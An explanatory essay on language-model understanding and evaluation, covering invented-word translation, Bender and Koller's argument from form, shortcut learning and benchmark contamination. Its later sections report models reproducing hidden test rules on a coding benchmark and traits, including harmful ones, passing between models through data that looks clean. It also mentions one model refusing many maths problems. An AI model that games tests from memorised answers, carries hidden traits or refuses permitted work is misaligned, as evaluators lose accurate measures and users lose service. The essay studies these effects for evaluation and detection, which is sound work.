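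Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, give an example from an unpublished text. A model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair", so the model got only one word wrong. On its own, the nonsense sentence could equally mean "He bought a used book". The model also had the rest of the passage as context, but the content words there were invented too.

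In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 translated 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. A second model scored how similar each translation was in meaning to the original, with 1 for identical texts. The average was 0.59. When the researchers compared each translation with a random passage of the same genre, the average was 0.43, so GPT-5.1 was not just writing typical podcasts and stories.

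A score of 0.59 is hard to interpret because Lupyan and Yang consider their measure unreliable in the middle of its range, where a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and some right details. One sentence in the study described an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture. Given only that sentence, the model wrote about a woman pacing in a small room, which scored 0.37. Given a longer passage, it wrote about a young person playing by a path. This scored 0.64, above the study's average, although the mare and the pasture were still missing.

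Some of the success came from memory. The highest score, 0.99, was for an extract from *Great Expectations*. To measure the effect of memory, the researchers compared nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in OpenAI's training data, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The familiar passages averaged 0.69 and the new ones 0.61. The difference was not reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real advantage. Memory is not essential, because one of the essays scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia passage on the same topic scored 0.54.

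The mistakes also suggest that models reconstruct a text rather than retrieve it. One passage explained that US federal law overrides state law and gave the labels on hearing aids as an example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got the legal principle right but gave cigarette warning labels as the example, apparently filling a gap with a more familiar case. The result was fluent and plausible, so a reader without the original could not have spotted the error.

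The researchers also made the passages harder in several ways:

| Further change to the passages | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| The word BLANK in place of every invented word | 0.59 |
| Most punctuation removed | 0.56 |
| Auxiliary verbs also replaced | 0.56 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.50 |
| Capital letters and numbers removed | 0.48 |

The BLANK result surprised Lupyan and Yang because the average score did not change, even though blanking out the words hides which ones recur. Scores did vary more from passage to passage. Removing capitals and numbers hurt performance the most, which suggests that the model relied on more than grammar. In a sports report published on the day of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into 88 receptions for 884 yards. It probably inferred from the numbers that the subject was American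 football, but it named the wrong teams.

Only models trained to reason before they answer did the task well, with Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5.1 second. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to reason did badly, and base models, trained only to predict the next token, could not do it at all. Reasoning had lowered most models' scores on Reber's task, but here it may let a model guess the topic and check the guess against the rest of the passage. The base models' failure is harder to interpret because they aren't trained to carry out requests, so they may have learned the relevant patterns without being able to use them on demand.

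People can do some of this too. In 2019 De Luca and Lupyan had adults read a 600-word children's story in invented words. After one reading, 38 percent correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". Nobody in a group that had not read the story chose it.

### How this differs from changing the letters

Translating these passages is a transfer test, because the content words change while the structure of English stays the same. But far more is familiar than in the letter-change experiments, since the word order, endings and function words are still English. The model can therefore start from what it has already learned.

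The translation task is harder in another way, because the model has to supply meanings and not just accept or reject a string. Patterns of repetition explain much of people's success with new letters, but they cannot explain the BLANK result, because making every content word identical leaves no such pattern. The model must instead have used links it learned from ordinary English between grammatical frames and the kinds of things people say in them. The experiment does not show that it could do the same in a language whose function words were also new.

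### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside the text. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to predict their replies, but has never seen anything they talk about. Bender and Koller argue that if one of the people were attacked by a bear and asked how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus could not give useful advice.

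In the small grammar, swapping T with V and P with X turns every legal string into another legal string. For example, TPXS becomes VXPS. Suppose T means "north" and V means "south". Reversing the meanings would leave the set of strings unchanged, so nobody could learn from the strings which letter had which meaning. English is much less symmetrical. Writers mention penguins with one pole and polar bears with the other, and clues like these make the invented-word passages solvable. Bender and Koller could reply that such clues only connect words to other words, and that nothing in the text connects the whole vocabulary to the world.

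A recent mathematical version concerns what a listener can recover from a single utterance. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, start by dividing the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning *M* after an utterance *U* into two parts:

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits and *C* is the context. The first part is uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context, and the second is what the context would clear up. They then prove a limit on *p*, the chance of recovering the right meaning from the utterance alone:

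*p* ≤ 1 − [H(*M* | *U*) − H₂(*p*)] / log₂(*k* − 1)

where *k* is the number of possible meanings and H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the listener is right. Suppose that an utterance leaves four meanings equally likely and that the context would settle which one the speaker intended. The uncertainty is 2 bits, and the highest *p* that satisfies the formula is 0.25, the score for guessing. No amount of training can raise it.

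Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 900,000 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and they did so in a fifth of these utterances. Cheng and Cotterell trained a small network to identify the intended pronoun from a language model's internal activity. The calculated limit was about 93 percent. A simple rule that copied any visible pronoun and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85 percent, and none of the six models tested did much better. Three of them had also trained on images, but this did not help because the information was in the scene, not the sentence.

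The theorem is sound, but it supports less than the paper's title suggests. It applies to anyone who has only the utterance. Even a native Mandarin speaker who overhears it through a wall cannot tell who is being asked about chewing gum. The limit therefore comes from missing context at the moment of listening, and the theorem does not show that a model cannot learn what words mean from text. A chatbot usually has some context from earlier in the conversation. Cheng and Cotterell also describe a 2021 proof by William Merrill and colleagues that comes closer to the original argument. It shows that in some languages even a perfect learner with unlimited text could not work out which expressions have the same meaning.

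The claim that models only ever follow surface patterns is stronger than Bender and Koller's. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested this stronger claim with descriptions of fictional languages whose rules conflict with common patterns in English. The prompts contained no examples of correct output, so a model that only wrote what usually comes next would tend to answer incorrectly. Each model answered 50 times per rule. At least one model clearly followed every rule, most models followed most of them, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly.

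These results are good evidence against the surface-only claim, but they do not refute the argument from form. A model could relate the words of an instruction to each other correctly without relating any of them to the world. Zimmerman and colleagues say that they have shown abstraction, not human-like understanding.

Colors would provide a more direct test. An experimenter could give a text-only model a few color words paired with measurements of the colors, then ask it to name other colors from their measurements. If it succeeded, text must already have taught it how colors relate to each other, so that it needed only a few examples to connect the words to the world. Failure would support Bender and Koller's view. A 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gives some reason to expect success, because it found that the internal activity of text-trained models partly reflects how similar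 colors look.

### How much exposure can teach

In 2023 Pablo Contreras Kallens, Ross Kristensen-McLachlan and Morten Christiansen argued that language models show how much of a language can be learned from experience with it. The models write grammatically without a built-in grammar, which many linguists had thought impossible. The three researchers accept that the models have clear weaknesses in meaning and in using language appropriately, so their argument is compatible with Bender and Koller's.

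Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn language and would rather that language models did not exist, agrees about the grammar. In his reply to *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), he argues that one working system is enough to prove that grammar can be learned without starting from rules or categories, even if the system needs an implausible amount of text and its words have no grounding in the world. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, is more cautious about what explains the models' success. He credits gradual learning from errors, but also network designs far more elaborate than early theorists of association imagined.

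Another reply gives reason to doubt that exposure is always enough. Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues tested models on a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99 percent of the correct sentences and 0.3 percent of the incorrect ones. The best model available in 2024 got 57 percent right, and most models scored below chance. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic text collection online has about 2.6 billion. Later models may do better, but the result shows that success in English is not evidence enough that exposure will suffice in other languages.

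The claim about exposure would be much stronger if models trained on about as much speech as a child hears, in several quite different languages, made the same generalizations as children. It would be weaker if the models kept failing on patterns that every child learns.

### One cause behind many answers

A different approach is to look at how a model produces its answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, applies an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990. Tacit knowledge, in this sense, is more than behavior that happens to fit a rule but less than a rule written down somewhere in the system. Davies set three conditions:

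1. **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs represent something, as sentences do.
2. **Causal systematicity.** One internal mechanism is responsible for all the answers that depend on the same fact or rule.
3. **Syntactic structure.** Related inputs share an internal feature that sets off that mechanism.

The second condition matters most. Suppose a network correctly completes ten sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is. It may have stored ten separate pairs of sentence and answer, or one link between the tower and Paris that all ten answers depend on. Its answers would be the same in either case until someone changed what it had stored. Changing one pair would alter one answer, while changing the shared link would alter all ten.

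Davies thought networks of this general kind could not meet the third condition, because the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar enough to trigger the same mechanism, and that the layer that first encodes a language model's input represents related words in similar ways.

Her main evidence for the second condition is a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered single facts inside GPT-J, an early language model. When they edited a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, the model usually also gave the new answer to differently worded prompts, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same, which is what a shared cause would produce.

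Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings, and some changed unrelated answers. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where the model stores a fact. Whether any of this counts as knowledge is also debatable, since a system could meet all three conditions without having beliefs.

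This account is testable, and it applies to rules as well as facts. It suggests that when a model defines a concept correctly but cannot apply it, the definition and the application depend on different mechanisms. If researchers changed the mechanism behind the definition and the model's examples changed to match, that would be evidence that both depend on the same knowledge. If the examples stayed the same, the definition would be closer to a memorized pair. But a shared mechanism would not answer Bender and Koller, because it could link "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" without linking either name to a real place in France.

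### Whether using language is enough

Futrell and Mahowald argue in their article that models learn real grammatical structure, but they deliberately leave open whether the models understand. Among their critics, Johan Bolhuis and colleagues consider the models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings. Children learn from sound, and nobody concludes that they know only patterns of sound. Researchers therefore need experiments to determine whether a particular model has learned hierarchical structure.

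The two sides also disagree about which experiments are fair. Elliot Murphy and colleagues asked models to draw a sentence's structure as a tree, and to judge a sentence made entirely of forms of the invented word "glart". Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects that his five-year-old uses language very well and cannot draw such trees either. In his view, "what counts is use". Participants in Reber's experiments could also use a structure without being able to describe it, so failing to describe one is poor evidence against a model too.

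Lupyan also argues that 800 million people a week would not keep using ChatGPT if it were only parroting. This argument is weaker, because people can find a product useful without knowing how it works or when it will fail. He notes that base models converse poorly despite all they have learned, and that a little fine-tuning changes this. Skill in using language therefore seems to need something besides next-token prediction.

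In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald go further than in their article and write that it is hard to maintain that the best models do not understand language at all. They agree with some critics that there is "something off" about learning only from which words occur together, with nothing to communicate. But developers now also train models on human ratings, images, and tasks that require a model to act. This does not weaken the argument from form for systems trained only on text, but the argument now applies to fewer of the systems people use.

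If understanding is judged by use, the evidence has to come from what a model can do with language, but a model may succeed by using shortcuts. Familiarity may be enough to produce a fluent answer to a familiar request, just as it may be enough for a person to judge a string correctly when it is made of familiar pairs. Success would be stronger evidence of understanding if the model followed unusual instructions in a new situation, through several changes of wording, where a misunderstanding would show. If performance collapsed once the familiar cues were removed, the model's earlier success would be weaker evidence.

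## Testing a language model for structural knowledge

A test score shows how often a model was right on one set of items. Whether it would also be right on items that look different depends on what it used to answer, and an evaluator can find that out only by choosing the items carefully. The laboratory research suggests a procedure:

1. **List the shortcuts.** Work out what someone would score by going only on surface similarity, such as familiar words, fragments or remembered examples.
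2. **Make similarity and structure disagree.** Include familiar-looking items that break the rule and unfamiliar-looking items that follow it, as psychologists did when they crossed grammaticality with chunk strength.
3. **Change the symbols.** Keep the rule but replace the names, numbers or wording, and give the model some way to learn what replaced what.
4. **Analyze errors item by item.** Look for what the wrong answers have in common, and check that the answer key is right.
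5. **Measure use and report separately.** Test whether the model applies the rule, then ask for the rule in a new conversation.
6. **State the conditions.** Say which kinds of items, prompts and model settings the result covers.

Items that break the rule should otherwise be as similar as possible to items that follow it, as in the minimal pairs that Hu and colleagues used.

### A worked evaluation

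In this hypothetical example, a shop fine-tunes a model on its past refund decisions. Its policy lets customers return an item within 30 days, or within 60 if they are members. Customers also give a reason. In the past, most people who wrote in time said the item was faulty, and most who wrote too late said they had changed their minds, so the reason predicts the decision well even though the policy ignores it.

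The shop tests the model on 1,000 new requests, and it decides 905 of them correctly.

| Request | Correct decision | Number | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, in time | refund | 450 | 432 (96%) |
| Changed mind, too late | refuse | 450 | 423 (94%) |
| Changed mind, in time | refund | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Faulty, too late | refuse | 50 | 26 (52%) |

The model scored 90.5 percent, but someone who looked only at the reason would score 90 percent, getting the first 900 requests right and the other 100 wrong. Only those 100 requests can show whether the model applies the policy, and it got 50 of them right, which is what guessing would give.

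The model was probably not guessing, though. Suppose the evaluator sorts the same 100 requests by how long the customer waited:

| Time since purchase | Model correct |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days, or more than 60 | 40 of 45 |
| 31 to 60 days | 10 of 55 |

Membership matters only between 31 and 60 days. The model seems to apply the time limit when the limit is the same for everyone, and to use the reason instead when it also has to check membership. The shop could train the model on more requests where membership matters, or send those requests to a person.

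To change the symbols, the evaluator might call members "Alder customers", set new limits of 20 and 45 days, and explain both changes in the prompt. A lower score could mean that the model relied on the old terms or that it had trouble with the new ones. A few direct questions, such as how long an Alder customer has to return an item, would help separate these explanations.

If the evaluator asked for the original policy in 20 new conversations and the model stated it correctly every time, the earlier result would still be 10 out of 55. The evaluator could also have the model write the policy as a program, much as Beger and colleagues did with puzzles, and then run the program on the same requests. If the program made no mistakes, the shop could use it in place of the model's own decisions.

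Estimating accuracy on critical items precisely also takes enough of them. With 50 correct out of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 60 percent. With 5 out of 10, it would run from about 19 to 81 percent. A random sample of 100 requests would include only about ten on which reason and policy disagree, so evaluators usually have to write such items themselves. Overall accuracy also depends on how common these requests are. If their share rose from 10 to 40 percent and the model did as well as before on each kind of request, its overall accuracy would fall from 90.5 to 77 percent.

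### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Real models can pick up shortcuts like this. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the order of parts of speech. If questions about countries tend to have one pattern and questions about films another, a model can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of the subject. A model that correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern.

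To control what the models had learned, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of an open model, OLMo 2, on 21,606 examples about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was neutral and said only that two things were associated. The researchers then tested the facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, had these accuracies:

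| Wording | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by more than half when a fact was written in another subject's sentence pattern, although the sentence still meant only that two things were associated. In the usual pattern, replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy. The smaller models' accuracy fell similarly with the trained wording, from 93 to 42 percent and from 92 to 51 percent.

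The models scored low with random words, which shows that they were not relying on the order of parts of speech alone. They seem to have needed a fairly fluent sentence as well. In the training data, the pattern perfectly predicted the subject, so the experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut but not how often they learn it in ordinary training.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in existing models. When they replaced words with synonyms in a task of judging whether a text was positive or negative, GPT-4o was 69 percent accurate on familiar patterns and 36 percent accurate on unfamiliar ones. This evidence is much weaker because the researchers did not know which patterns GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar for a given text if the model had answered correctly with it. A model that gets an item right in one wording will usually get it right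 with synonyms too, so some gap would appear even if the model had never linked patterns with subjects. They also did not test models trained to reason, which most current models are.

### Tests that leak into training

A model may also have seen a test's items in its training data, in which case researchers call the test contaminated. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked four recent base models for contamination on 20 standard tests. They gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, none of which was in the prompt.

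Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. The method can produce false positives. All four models reproduced 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one can easily produce the other.

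Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The adjusted scores are better read as a lower limit than as an estimate of ability, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score fell from 98.6 to 14.2 percent, but only 14.6 percent of the items had not leaked, so it got about 97 percent of those right. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same calculation gives about 86 percent for items that had not leaked and 92 percent for those that had. These results do not rule out further leakage, since the model may have trained on items that it did not reproduce.

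Testing each item in both its original wording and a paraphrase avoids this problem, because a model with the skill should do equally well on both, while one that has memorized the item should do better on the original. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this method and reaches the conclusion in its title. A ranking may therefore be reliable despite contamination, but a shop that wants to know how often a model will be right needs an accurate score.

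Commercial models have the same problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped relying on a widely used set of programming tasks. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI also audited the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

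OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later reported that the best pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Models improved quickly in that period, but we can't tell from a pass rate alone how much of the gain would carry over to unpublished tasks. Newly invented grammars avoid this problem, which is one reason Ghosh and colleagues give for using them.

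### Problems with altered wording or numbers

An evaluator can also alter a published problem. Qin and colleagues repeated MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of the altered tasks may simply be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

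The evidence about the Kimi model is more direct. One task asked for a four-part harmonization in the style of Bach without mentioning vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the task's hidden tests check. It stated apparent hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. In an earlier report cited by Qin and colleagues, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying such a rule after an edit to the task contradicted it. Rules that conflict with a version the model remembers make especially good test items.

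Results of this kind can go out of date quickly, as work on arithmetic problems shows. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding a single clause to a school arithmetic problem could cut models' accuracy by up to 65 percent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 problems behind that study. The stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording, but did worst on questions with impossible premises, which they tended to answer instead of pointing out the problem. Such a question might ask how many boys are in a class of 20 children that has 25 girls. It looks like an ordinary school problem, so a model relying on familiarity would tend to give a number.

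Leading models also cope with much stranger changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag, to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. They told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while open models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored poorly, but it had refused to answer many of the problems, and average scores don't distinguish refusals from failures of reasoning.

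The transformations left the numbers and answers unchanged, and the problems came from the 2024 and 2025 competitions. A model that had memorized the answers could therefore decode a problem and recall the answer without solving it. The test is good evidence that leading models do not depend on the usual appearance of the text, but an evaluator would also have to change the numbers to rule out memorization.

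Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse as the number of earlier problems grew. Scores on single questions may therefore overstate how well such models do late in a long session.

### Traits that readers cannot find in the data

All these tests assume that the evaluator knows what the model might have learned. In subliminal learning, even careful reading of the training data may not reveal this. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the "student", on the numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that these students named owls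 as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers. "Subliminal" here means only that readers see no sign of the trait, and implies nothing about awareness in the model.

Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary prose can also carry a trait. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. An AI judge removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was still 18 points when every original sentence criticized dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight more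 kinds of training task, again with large differences between animals, and describes a method for detecting and preventing it.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers could carry a preference:

1. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction.
2. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes.
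3. Fine-tuning pushes the student to predict those numbers, and the student does so partly by acquiring a similar shift.
4. The same shift affects the student's answers about animals.

When the researchers removed the shift while the teacher was writing, the numbers lost nearly all their effect. Adding the shift directly to an untrained model also predicted fairly well which animals would transfer.

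Researchers disagree about what subliminal learning requires. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect even when they trained all the weights, though their model was very small.

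The preference usually transfers better when teacher and student are copies of the same model, but they do not have to be. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with small Pythia models, 97 percent of students that shared a model with their teacher came to favor the animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 points. When the two models differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training data, only 19 percent of students did, with a median gain of less than one point. Copies had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as the numbers it wrote.

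Tang and colleagues also tested which property of the numbers transmitted the preference, using random sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number occurred. These sequences preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in four larger OLMo models. To notice such a signal, a reader would have to compare the frequencies of hundreds of numbers with those from a neutral teacher, and would still not know that the difference was related to owls. In McGeorge and Burton's experiment with four-digit numbers, researchers overlooked a simpler side effect of this kind, a shortage of repeated digits.

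An evaluator therefore has to test the trained model even after suspicious passages have been removed from its data. Comparing it with a control model trained on the same kind of data from a neutral teacher shows which changes came from the original teacher's trait. The test should use the prompts that the model will receive in practice. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers about favorite animals with that prompt but in only 1 percent with Qwen's default prompt, so an evaluator who used only the default would have missed the preference.

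Gisler and colleagues also suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. This helps, but Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees.

### People use surface cues too

One objection is that people would fail some of these tests. People accept illegal strings made of familiar fragments, and students can recite definitions they cannot apply. If relying on surface cues counts against a model's understanding, it should also count against a person's.

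The objection is fair when someone compares models with an idealized person, and it can be addressed by giving people the same items. It matters less when deciding how far to rely on a particular model. The shop in the example needs to know which requests its model will get wrong, and those errors do the same harm whether or not its clerks make them too. The clerks' habits would also differ somewhat, so one might catch another's mistake, whereas a single model that handles every request will tend to repeat the same mistake.

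Interviews and exams may also be better tests for people than for models. A clerk who can explain the membership rule will usually apply it, but Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often failed to apply concepts they had just defined correctly. A model's good explanation is therefore weak evidence that it will decide correctly.

A model that relies on a surface cue can still be good enough for some uses. If a wrong refund costs a few dollars and customers can appeal, a model that mostly follows the stated reason may be acceptable, as long as future requests resemble past ones. If a hospital wants a model to check drug doses, errors on a few unusual patients could matter more than average accuracy, so the hospital would need to score the model separately on those patients before using it.
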